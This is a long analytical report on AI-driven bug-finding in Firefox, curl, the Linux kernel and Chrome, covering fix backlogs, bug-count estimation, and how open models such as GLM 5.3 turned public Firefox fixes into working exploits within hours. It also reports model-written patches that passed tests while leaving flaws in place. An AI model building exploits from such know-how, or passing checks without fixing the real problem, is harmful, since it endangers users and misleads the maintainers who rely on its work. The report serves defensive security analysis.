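Some readers of Mozilla's May account also wanted the prompts, so that others could repeat the work with models they already had. Mozilla described the central instruction and wrote that its first prompts resembled ones already public, but it did not publish the full set. Outsiders can check individual bugs as Mozilla makes them public, but without the prompts, the list of files and the budget, they cannot rerun the search with Opus or a cheaper model to see how many of the 271 it would find.

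## Mozilla's advice to other projects and how others have fared

In its May account, Mozilla urged other developers to search their own software the same way and promised they would find bugs. By December several projects had tried it, or had outsiders do it for them. The results ranged from one minor flaw in curl to 948 serious ones in the Linux kernel.

### The steps

Mozilla recommended some of these steps outright. The others come from Mozilla's description of what worked for Firefox.

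1. Start now, with a model anyone can use. Mozilla found serious bugs with public models before it had Mythos Preview. A project that waits for a better model leaves those bugs for attackers, and will have no working system when the better model arrives.
2. Begin with a simple prompt like Mozilla's. A team that designs something elaborate first is guessing, because it has not yet seen how the model fails on its code.
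3. Watch the first runs and adjust. A model may misunderstand the project, for example by treating a developer's setting as one that ordinary users have. An engineer can correct that in one run. If nobody notices, a hundred parallel runs will repeat the mistake.
4. Accept a finding only with a test case. Otherwise developers have to disprove plausible stories by hand, as curl's did in 2025.
5. Connect the search to the project's normal handling of bugs, so that each finding gets a severity rating, an owner and a release date. Without this, the search produces a growing list of flaws that nobody is fixing. Sylvestre Ledru, a director of engineering at Mozilla, gave similar advice in a talk at a security conference, according to Pass the SALT's *Firefox & security LLM* (2026).
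6. Change models when better ones appear, and search again. A scan that finds nothing shows only what one model could find with one budget.

### What Firefox already had

Most projects would find these steps harder than Mozilla did. Mozilla's fuzzing tools and AddressSanitizer builds gave the model reliable feedback from the start. Mozilla also had a paid security team, more than a hundred people to contribute code, and early access to Mythos.

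The technical part of this lead is shrinking. AddressSanitizer comes free with the common C and C++ compilers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) described how engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used the GPT-5.5-Cyber model to build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in less than a day. The engineers estimated that this would normally take at least several weeks. They were specialists who knew what to ask for, so a volunteer might need longer.

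A model can build the tools overnight, but the staff are harder to replace because someone who knows the program still has to decide whether a finding matters and whether the fix is right.

### How a small project could adapt the advice

Suppose three volunteers maintain a library that reads image files, and together they can spare ten hours a week for security. If each confirmed bug takes five hours to assess, fix, review and release, they can handle about eight a month.

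They could start by listing the source files that process untrusted images and writing half a page on what counts as a vulnerability. The half page would cover who controls the input, which settings ordinary users have, and which risks the documentation already leaves to the programs that use the library. They would then build the library with AddressSanitizer and give a coding agent one file at a time. A successful test case would be an image that crashes the unmodified library.

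After eight confirmed bugs, they would stop scanning, fix them, add the eight images to the library's regular tests, and start again the following month. One run on each of 60 files would cost $1,200 at $20 a run, roughly the cost per run in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

Stopping after eight bugs leaves others in the code, but so does finding 50 and fixing only eight. The longer list also has to stay secret, because each entry includes instructions for causing the crash. With the limit, the volunteers might miss the worst bug, so they should begin with the most exposed files. They could instead scan everything and fix the most serious findings first, but they would then depend on the model's severity ratings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

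Checking new changes also limits the number of findings, since people write only so much new code. Mozilla expected this to work at least as well as searching whole files. Curl already uses AI tools to review proposed changes, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that these tools regularly catch mistakes before the project accepts the changes.

A little evidence suggests that careful, small-scale reporting works. Cornelißen's service has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, after checking each finding and attaching proof, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. He credits the checking, but he is describing his own service, and he doesn't say how serious the bugs were or how long the projects had to fix them.

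### Curl's scan with Mythos

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, and signed a contract. After he had waited weeks for access, someone who already had the model ran the scan for him, and he received the report on 6 May.

The report on curl covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of review, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and very few of those were wrong.

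The person who ran the scan had not followed Mozilla's method. According to the report, the model read the source code and confirmed each suspicion by reading it again. The report doesn't mention running test cases. However, a test case might not have caught the three false positives, because curl could have behaved exactly as the model predicted and the documentation would still have made that behavior the caller's responsibility. A written description of what the project considers a vulnerability would have been more useful for those three.

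Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. But he thought all modern AI models were significantly better than traditional code analysers at finding flaws, and that any project that had never used AI would probably find a huge number of them.

Over the previous eight to ten months, scans of curl by AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more CVEs. The easier bugs had therefore already been fixed when Mythos searched the code.

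The scan also missed many flaws. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project confirmed in 2026, so the scan's single finding in May was a poor guide to how many remained.

### The Linux kernel and Chrome

The result was very different for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones. OpenAI built a system that finds flaws, writes exploits for them and proposes patches. In one run it validated 948 local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who can already run programs on a computer take full control of it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, puts the cost of using the model at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

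OpenAI's standard of proof was stricter than Mozilla's, which does not require an exploit. OpenAI's system identified 1,724 flaws and used 948 of them to gain administrator access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

OpenAI had already searched the kernel with GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in June it reported hundreds of suspected issues and 24 working privilege escalation exploits. The run announced in November used GPT-6 Cyber. The increase from 24 to 948 supports Mozilla's advice to search again with each better model, although OpenAI had probably also improved its system and spent more.

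By June, OpenAI's researchers had found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Three were only days old when the researchers reported them and Google fixed them. OpenAI counted only exploitable bugs in one component and worked from outside Google, so its total can't be compared directly with Firefox's 271.

### Why the results differ

| Search in 2026 | Lines of code | What the searchers or maintainers counted | Number |
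|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, April | Tens of millions | Bugs with a security rating | 271 |
| Curl, May | About 180,000 | Vulnerabilities curl accepted | 1 |
| Curl, November | About 180,000 | Vulnerabilities curl accepted | 5 |
| Linux kernel, November | About 40 million | Flaws with a working exploit | 948 |

Mythos found 271 security bugs in Firefox and one in curl, but much of that gap comes from the difference in size. If Firefox has 20 million lines of code, Mythos found about 14 bugs per million lines. At that rate, it would have found two or three in curl, so one is a modest shortfall.

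Mozilla's pipeline mainly found memory errors, but only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 were mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. A search that relied on crashes would have missed most of the other 67. The Mythos report found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl at all and credited curl's defences, such as buffers with a fixed maximum size and limits on every number it reads.

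Projects also differ in which bugs they count as vulnerabilities. By November, curl had become stricter and classed most of the claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, as ordinary bugs. Mozilla assumes the worst when it is unsure, so it might have rated some of them as low-severity vulnerabilities.

The searches also differed in effort. Mozilla's engineers spent weeks adapting their harness, and OpenAI spent more than a million dollars on one run, while curl's May report came from one person's scan.

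### Thousands of reports and few fixes

Mozilla announced its 271 bugs after fixing them, so by definition it had fixed all of them. Elsewhere, fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which had these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
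| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reviewed these figures and Anthropic's ledger, which lists each finding but withholds its details until the time allowed for a fix has passed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since September but only 15 fixes, bringing total fixes to 217. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws were with maintainers and that Anthropic had yet to report 193 others.

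The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws, as Cornelißen pointed out, and only 217 of them are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but the ledger may lag behind the fixes. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's total, though its count may include flaws outside the ledger, such as the 22 in Firefox 148.

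Comparing either figure with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, who had not been told about most of them. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. In May the share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to dashboard figures quoted by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists. The share patched had roughly doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

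VulnCheck also criticised the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the rise doesn't show, as VulnCheck thought, that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates are still a failure, and annoying for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of them.

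VulnCheck had better reason to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives. The rate covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about one in six, and includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A high rate also may not mean that many of the findings are dangerous. Curl agreed that 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 reports, or 91%, described something to fix, but only 11% were vulnerabilities.

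Several steps are slow because people have to do them. Anthropic cannot check its findings fast enough, and has not had the capacity to report many of those it has confirmed. Maintainers then have to understand each report and fix the code. Curl's developers worked hard on their 45 reports in the weeks after receiving them, but eleven of the bugs were still unresolved when Stenberg wrote about the work. The three volunteers in the earlier example would need about five months to handle the 41 real problems.

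The Linux kernel has far more developers, and they are struggling too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, the kernel was approaching a record 2,000 CVEs per release, and its maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed". OpenAI wrote that the maintainers were moving quickly to patch the flaws it had reported. They may be working quickly and still falling behind.

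AI-written patches have not removed the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated vulnerabilities. Few patches closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved, which was the test for success. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so models may do better on ordinary bugs. Still, a patch is of little use to a volunteer who cannot judge whether it is good.

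Companies with paid staff have coped better. By May, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches, according to Anthropic, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

### Access, money and help

These results support the complaint that AI bug-finding favours rich projects. Mozilla and large companies had Mythos in the spring, while curl, which has more than twenty billion installations, waited weeks and never got direct access. A volunteer project also could not pay OpenAI's $1.2 million bill.

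Paying for the computing may be the smaller problem. If costs grew in proportion to the amount of code, a search like OpenAI's of the kernel would cost about $5,400 for a program of curl's size. That is a lot for a volunteer but not for a sponsor. Finding a sponsor for the months of skilled work that follow would be much harder.

Anthropic has mainly offered free scans and free use of its models. It launched OSS Scanner on 8 October because it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects that join receive the model's reports without a person checking them first. The reports include steps to reproduce each flaw and sometimes a patch.

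Early findings were mostly accurate. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged 85 valid, 11 real but duplicated, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, said that even the unchecked reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. Like Mozilla, he valued proof above all, saying that when a report includes a working exploit, "that's basically job done for an engineer".

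Projects can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as untrusted and how to rate severity. They can also pause the reports, and unchecked findings have no automatic 90-day disclosure deadline, so a small team can control its workload. But the service is for established, important projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many other projects are already overwhelmed, and these stand to gain the least from the service.

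In August, Anthropic also committed $35 million in model credits to open-source security. The grants can fund patching of widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that others can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objected that "credits are not maintainers", because credits help only projects that already have people to use them.

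OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme deals with that objection more directly. Engineers from Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it, remove duplicates, correct the severity rating, and write and test patches. Maintainers decide what to accept. Projects also receive free tools and credits. Curl, Python and the Go programming language were among the first participants. By 22 June the engineers had found hundreds of security issues in 19 projects, and the projects had accepted dozens of patches. Anthropic's reports had reached 680 projects by November, so this kind of help would have to expand greatly to cover them all.

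To share the work more widely, curl has asked people since 26 October to report suspected flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can assess them or submit a fix. Attackers can read those reports too, but curl keeps reports of more serious flaws private. Stenberg filed OSS Scanner's 45 reports publicly over several days to avoid overloading his team. Most described problems that no user had run into, and he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later scans produced equally trivial findings.

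## May to December 2026: whether Firefox began to run out of bugs

When OpenAI searched the Linux kernel again with a better model, it found far more exploitable flaws than before. Holley had been more optimistic about Firefox. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes his April post, in which he called the browser's defects "finite" and wrote that defenders could "finally find them all".

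Any program has a finite number of bugs, so the first part is true of all software. The second part is a prediction, and later releases give some evidence about it. If Mozilla were running out of old bugs, repeated searches should find fewer of them, even with better models, and most newly discovered bugs should be in recently written code.

### Security fixes after April

Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 153* (2026) lists 63 CVEs. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reports 76 vulnerabilities in the late September release, presumably Firefox 157. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) covers the next version, and Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers the one after that.

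| Firefox release | Date in 2026 | Security entries |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 21 April | about 40 |
| 153 | 21 July | 63 |
| 157 (presumably) | late September | 76 |
| 158 | 13 October | 77 |
| 159 | 27 October | 167 |
| 159.0.1 | 3 November | 1 |

Mozilla changed what it counts during this period, so the apparent steady rise in these figures up to Firefox 159 is misleading. In Firefox 150 it put 316 bugs under three shared CVEs. Firefox 153 still had three shared entries, one of which credits fourteen people as well as the fuzzing team, so it probably covers many bugs. By October Mozilla had stopped grouping bugs this way. Its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) opens with a note that Mozilla now issues "an advisory for every individual bug". Under that rule, Firefox 150 would have had about 350 entries instead of about 40, and the count would have fallen by half between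 Firefox 150 and 159.

Mozilla also shortened its release cycle from four weeks to two in September so that fixes would reach users sooner. It released Firefox 158 to 161 two weeks apart, the last on 24 November, with smaller updates in the weeks between. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026), which covers one of those smaller updates, has a single entry. Other things being equal, a version that collects two weeks of fixes should have about half as many as one that collects four.

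Monthly totals avoid most of these problems. Firefox 158 and 159 together had 244 entries in October, not counting the small update between them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. October's total was therefore well below the April peak but still more than eleven times the 2025 average.

Near the end of October, Mozilla stated that since February it had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. It didn't give the number, but the 2025 average allows a rough estimate for the nine months from February to October:

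9 × 21.5 × 7 ≈ 1,350

Mozilla had shipped 560 of these by the end of April. That leaves about 790 for the next six months, or roughly 130 a month. If October had at least 244, the five months before it averaged about 110. The number of fixes apparently dropped sharply after April and rose again in the autumn. The estimate could easily be off by a few dozen a month, since "more than seven" is only a minimum, but it does not fit a steady decline towards zero.

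Fix counts can also rise because people search harder or because old reports get fixed. The first twenty entries for Firefox 158, all rated high, include bug numbers about 36,000 apart. At the rate Bugzilla assigned numbers in 2026, the oldest report was probably filed about five months before the newest. Some of that time may have passed before anyone realised that the older bug affected security.

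Of the same twenty entries, nine credit Mozilla, six credit OpenAI, and five credit other people. Four of Mozilla's nine are sandbox escapes. Mozilla's harness had been looking for them since its first experiments with Opus 4.6, so eight months later Mozilla was still finding serious bugs of the kind it had searched for first.

### The 81 bugs found by GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI announced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Only selected customers could use it at first. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and shown that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI's researchers gave Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and proposed fixes.

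EconoTimes notes that Mozilla assigned the high ratings, so the 81 are best compared with the 180 high-severity bugs among Mythos's 271. GPT-6 Cyber found almost half as many high-severity bugs as Mythos had, and Mozilla had since fixed more than a thousand security bugs in Firefox. Mozilla had itself been using leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February.

These finds may also explain much of the rise in October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) cites a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the advisory for Firefox 159. That advisory had 90 more entries than the previous release's. If it included most of the 81, the number of bugs from other sources had stayed roughly level.

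The 81 flaws have different implications for the earlier scans depending on why those scans missed them. Some of the flawed code may not have existed yet. The older model may have missed other flaws by chance, because a model takes a different path through the code on each run, and one more run might have found them. The rest may have been too hard for it to find. More runs with the old model would help find flaws missed by chance, but only a better model would help with those that were too hard.

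Engineers could tell these cases apart by looking up when each flawed line was added to Firefox, then running the older model on the same files several more times. The total of 81 is not enough to do this, but unless developers had added dozens of serious bugs in a few months, Mozilla's search cannot have found nearly everything by the autumn.

All three bugs credited to OpenAI in Firefox 153 were in the JavaScript engine, as were five of the six credited to it among the first entries for Firefox 158. The advisories do not name a model, so GPT-6 Cyber may not have found all of these. Anthropic had started its search in this engine, and sfink remembered that the rush of reports from Opus had mostly died down there. In hindsight, Opus had probably found most of the bugs it could find there. But the engine changes often, so some of OpenAI's bugs may have been recent.

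The 30 reassessed problems were more serious than first assessed, although critics had suspected Mozilla of overrating the severity of its bugs. Engineers who rate hundreds of bugs without trying to exploit them are likely to overrate some and underrate others.

### Estimating how many bugs are left

Two independent searches of the same code can give an estimate of how many bugs both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

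Suppose one scan finds 200 bugs, another finds 150, and 60 of these are the same. The second scan found 60 of the first scan's 200 bugs, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 150 bugs are 30% of the total:

200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

Together the scans have found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different bugs, so 210 are left.

The weak point is the assumption that every bug is equally easy to find. Bugs differ a great deal, and two scans will tend to find the same easy ones. In this invented case, the scans report the same numbers as before, but the code contains 920 bugs:

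| | In the code | First scan | Second scan | Both scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 80 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Hard bugs | 840 | 140 | 90 | 15 |
| Total | 920 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

Each scan finds three quarters of the easy bugs, so most of the overlap comes from that small group. Anyone who sees only the totals will conclude that the second scan finds 30% of all bugs, but it finds only about 11% of the hard ones, so the estimate of 500 is 420 too low.

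The method also cannot count bugs that neither scan can detect. If the code had another 500 logic flaws that never cause a crash, two crash-based scans would still report 200, 150 and 60. Firefox probably has many flaws of this kind. Apart from the three shared entries, Firefox 153 had 60 CVEs, nearly all apparently from outsiders. At least 32 of their titles describe a broken rule, such as one site accessing another's data or a page bypassing a protection, and do not mention a memory error. Mozilla's pipeline would have had trouble detecting most of these even if it had triggered them.

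The estimate can also be too high. If one scan covers mainly the JavaScript engine and the other mainly networking, they will have few bugs in common even if there are few bugs in total. The overlap will also be small if developers fix the first scan's bugs before the second scan begins. In the autumn, GPT-6 Cyber could not find bugs that Mozilla had removed in April, so the formula cannot be applied to the 271 and the 81.

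Running two models on the same old copy of Firefox, such as version 149, would avoid this problem. Engineers would have to work out which of the two models' findings had the same cause, and two models in the same harness would still both miss any bugs that the harness can't detect. The resulting estimate would be most useful as a minimum. If it were several thousand, for example, nobody could reasonably expect to find the last bug soon.

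### New bugs and the scanning of patches

Holley's argument is about bugs already in the code, but developers keep adding new ones. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer, Firefox 153 alone introduced built-in containers, which separate a user's activities on different sites, and a new permission for extensions that open local files. Features like these need new code, some of it close to important security boundaries.

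Suppose developers add ten security bugs a month, and searches find a fifth of the bugs in the code each month. While the code has 500 bugs, the searches find 100 a month and the total falls quickly. At 50 bugs they find only ten, the same number that developers add, and the total stops falling:

10 ÷ 0.2 = 50

A better model that finds two fifths of the bugs each month would lower the level to 25. Mozilla could get the same result with the old model by catching half of the new bugs before they enter the code. Finding every bug would require catching all the new ones too.

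In May, Mozilla planned to add its pipeline to its continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests changes to Firefox. According to HEAL Security's *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos*, the aim was to scan patches as they were added to the code, in addition to searching whole files. By October, Mozilla was checking code changes for new defects.

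Scanning a patch involves much less code than scanning the whole browser. The developer who wrote the patch still remembers it and can often fix it before release. The model can also check the new version against the old, which might have exposed the wrong comparison in the WebAssembly compiler.

But a change can be dangerous because of code it does not touch. For example, a model given only the patch containing the NaN flaw would have had little chance of finding it. The model would have needed the rest of the source code and enough time to trace the number into the JavaScript engine.

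A patch can also make an old mistake exploitable, for instance by letting web pages reach a function that only Firefox itself used to call. Checking only the changed lines would miss the mistake, because it is in the older function. Mozilla therefore still needs to recheck old files, especially when the code around them changes.

### Contests and real attacks

Successful attacks would be more direct evidence than fix counts, because an attacker can only use bugs that are still there. At Pwn2Own in May 2025, before the AI searches, neither Firefox exploit escaped the sandbox. Mozilla released fixes for both within 11 hours of the second demonstration, compared with 21 hours the year before, according to Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025).

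Mozilla's severity ratings provide a little evidence about real attacks since April 2026. The advisories for Firefox 153, 158 and 159.0.1 are all rated high overall. Mozilla would normally have rated them critical if it had known of attacks that used the bugs fixed in those versions, so it apparently knew of none. Antipov's headline describes nearly half of September's 76 bugs as critical, but this probably refers to the rating that Mozilla calls high.

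Three releases don't prove that nobody attacked Firefox during those months, because Mozilla can rate a bug only on what it knows. In 2024, RomCom was already using its exploit when ESET came across the server that hosted it. A group that attacks a few chosen victims may go unnoticed for much longer.

Later contests will be harder to interpret than the one in 2025, because the contestants can use better models too. If they escape the sandbox again, Firefox may still have many such bugs, or finding one of the last few may have become much easier. A contest without an escape would be stronger evidence for Holley's prediction, if skilled teams had seriously tried.

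## Whether cheap bug-finding helps defenders or attackers more

Cheaper bug-finding could make Firefox safer even if Mozilla never finds the last bug. Holley went further in April and claimed defenders now had a chance "to win, decisively". But attackers can also use AI to search Firefox's public source code, and they can study Mozilla's fixes.

### Holley's argument

In Holley's account, browser makers had until then fought attackers roughly to a draw. They never expected to get rid of every exploit. They tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to use one and risk losing it. Mozilla published his reasons for expecting better, which amount to this:

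1. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to close them all.
2. Fuzzers missed some bugs that a skilled person could find. An attacker could spend months of costly work on finding one of these, but defenders could not afford to find them all that way.
3. AI models now find the same bugs cheaply.
4. Defenders can therefore afford to look for all of them, and the attacker's advantage shrinks.

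Searching has become cheaper for attackers too, so the lower price alone doesn't show that defenders gain more. Suppose a program has 100 bugs that cost $100,000 each to find, and its maker can spend $1 million. An attacker needs only one bug, for $100,000, while the maker would need $10 million to find them all. If the price falls to $1,000 per bug, the attacker pays $1,000 and the maker $100,000. The maker still has to spend a hundred times as much as the attacker, but it can now afford to. Once it has fixed all 100 bugs, the attacker has nothing left to find. If it fixes only half of them, an attacker can still find one for perhaps $2,000, far less than the original $100,000.

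Holley's argument therefore works only if defenders fix most of their bugs before attackers have similar tools. It assumes that defenders get the best models first, that fixes arrive faster than attacks, and that users install the fixes. Holley added in a footnote that people must also still be able to understand the code. If programmers use AI to write software too complicated for people to follow, its bugs may become harder to find as quickly as models get better at finding them.

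Some security researchers are more worried about attackers. The essay *a year to fix security* calls the threat imminent because anyone can now download and modify a model close to the best available. It estimates that the hardware costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), argues that a flaw with a published fix can be more dangerous than one nobody knows about, because the fix helps attackers find the flaw and many devices don't have the fix yet.

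### How long defenders have a model to themselves

Mozilla had Mythos Preview while the public did not. In October, Mozilla said this early access had let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

The British government's AI Security Institute has measured how long such a lead lasts by comparing closed models, which people can use only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

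GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fits that estimate. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview had scored 83%. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. CyberGym uses known bugs, so the score doesn't show that GLM 5.3 could have found the 271 flaws in Firefox. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits, it scored lower than two American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

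Like Anthropic, Z.ai began by giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. A company can keep a closed model restricted for as long as it likes, but it cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Four months was plenty of time for Mozilla to ship fixes for the 271 bugs, but not enough for many smaller projects, which had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Defenders also don't always get a head start. Mozilla began its own search in February with Opus 4.6, which attackers could use too.

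### How a fix can help an attacker

Finding bugs first helps defenders less if their fixes reveal the bugs to attackers. Once a developer adds a fix to Firefox's public code, an attacker can compare the new version with the old and may be able to work out what was wrong. The attacker could then exploit the bug against anyone still running the old version.

Browser makers call this period the patch gap. Ressler (2023) defined Chrome's patch gap in *The Chromium Chronicle #32* as the time between a developer adding a fix to the public code and Google shipping it in the stable version. She warned that exploit brokers, who buy and sell attacks, also watch the code. Even after the fix ships, users remain at risk until they install the update and restart the browser.

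*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), a post for Google's Project Zero, lists the stages between a bug report and a protected user. Developers assess the report, write the fix and test it. Sometimes another company, such as a mobile network, has to approve the update. Users then have to receive it, and some have to restart before it takes effect. Firefox's patch gap opens when the fix enters the public code, so attackers can see the fix during the testing that follows.

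This used to be less of a problem because few people could turn a fix into an exploit quickly. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. They also cite the security company Mandiant, which studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

Anthropic tested how quickly its models could turn public fixes into working exploits, using 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine from versions 148 and 149. The median time from public fix to release was 19 days. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had exploited eight of the 18 flaws in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 one. For the first flaw, an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had an exploit about 18 days before Firefox 148 came out.

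The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. As in Anthropic's earlier tests, the target was the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox. The researchers also gave the models the right fixes to examine. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary changes, so a real attacker would have to recognise them among all the other changes to Firefox.

### What GLM 5.3 did to six versions of Firefox

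The research organisation Epoch AI removed both of these advantages and used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone could download. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model successfully attacked the complete browser in all six versions they tried. If someone using one of those versions had opened the attacker's web page, the page could have read a file from their computer and sent it away without them clicking on anything.

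*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) covers every Firefox release that was current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. The model received only information that was public on the day of each release. After an initial instruction, it worked without further help, recognised the disguised security fixes and chose which flaws to use. Mozilla's disguises did not stop this model, though they may still mislead some people.

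Each successful attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. A new attacker would therefore pay considerably more for the first attack than for the next. No company that hosted the model blocked the work, but the researchers had presented it as a security exercise.

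The published fixes alone were not enough to build the attacks, at least against the most recent versions. Those attacks combined a flaw that Mozilla had already publicly fixed with one that nobody had published. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Mozilla's own searches had evidently missed it for more than eight months. The next attacker will need to find another flaw to replace it.

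Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, but they failed. Chrome's source code is mostly public too, so an open-source browser can withstand at least this much effort. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

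Their experiment still weakens Holley's argument. Only a very good model can find a subtle bug in tens of millions of lines of code, but a weaker one may be able to exploit the bug once a fix shows where it is. In October, Mozilla reported signs that GLM 5.3 could do this with some of the bugs that stronger models had found. Each fix makes Firefox safer for people who have the update but temporarily more dangerous for those who don't. Mozilla has shipped more than a thousand such fixes since February.

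### Faster releases and hidden tests

Mozilla's simplest answer is to ship fixes sooner. In the spring it began releasing small updates about once a week instead of once a month, and in September it halved the time between main versions.

Weekly updates are a big improvement on the median gap of 19 days, but they may not be fast enough. Suppose a fix becomes public halfway between two updates, three and a half days before users can install it. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit would have it ready a day and a half before the update. Mozilla can't ship each fix immediately, because a new version needs several days of testing.

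Mozilla has a much faster channel for some emergencies. On 17 October it learned that someone had compromised the private keys behind eight security certificates, which attackers could have used to impersonate websites. Mozilla's *Protecting Firefox users following the compromise of eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026) describes how engineers added the certificates to a blocklist that Firefox downloads without an update or a restart. The block was available to everyone with standard settings in less than three hours. This works because Firefox already has the code to refuse a certificate on the list, whereas fixing a use-after-free in C++ requires new code. Silvanovich describes several systems that large companies use to fix a few urgent flaws faster than usual, but they could not handle a hundred fixes a month.

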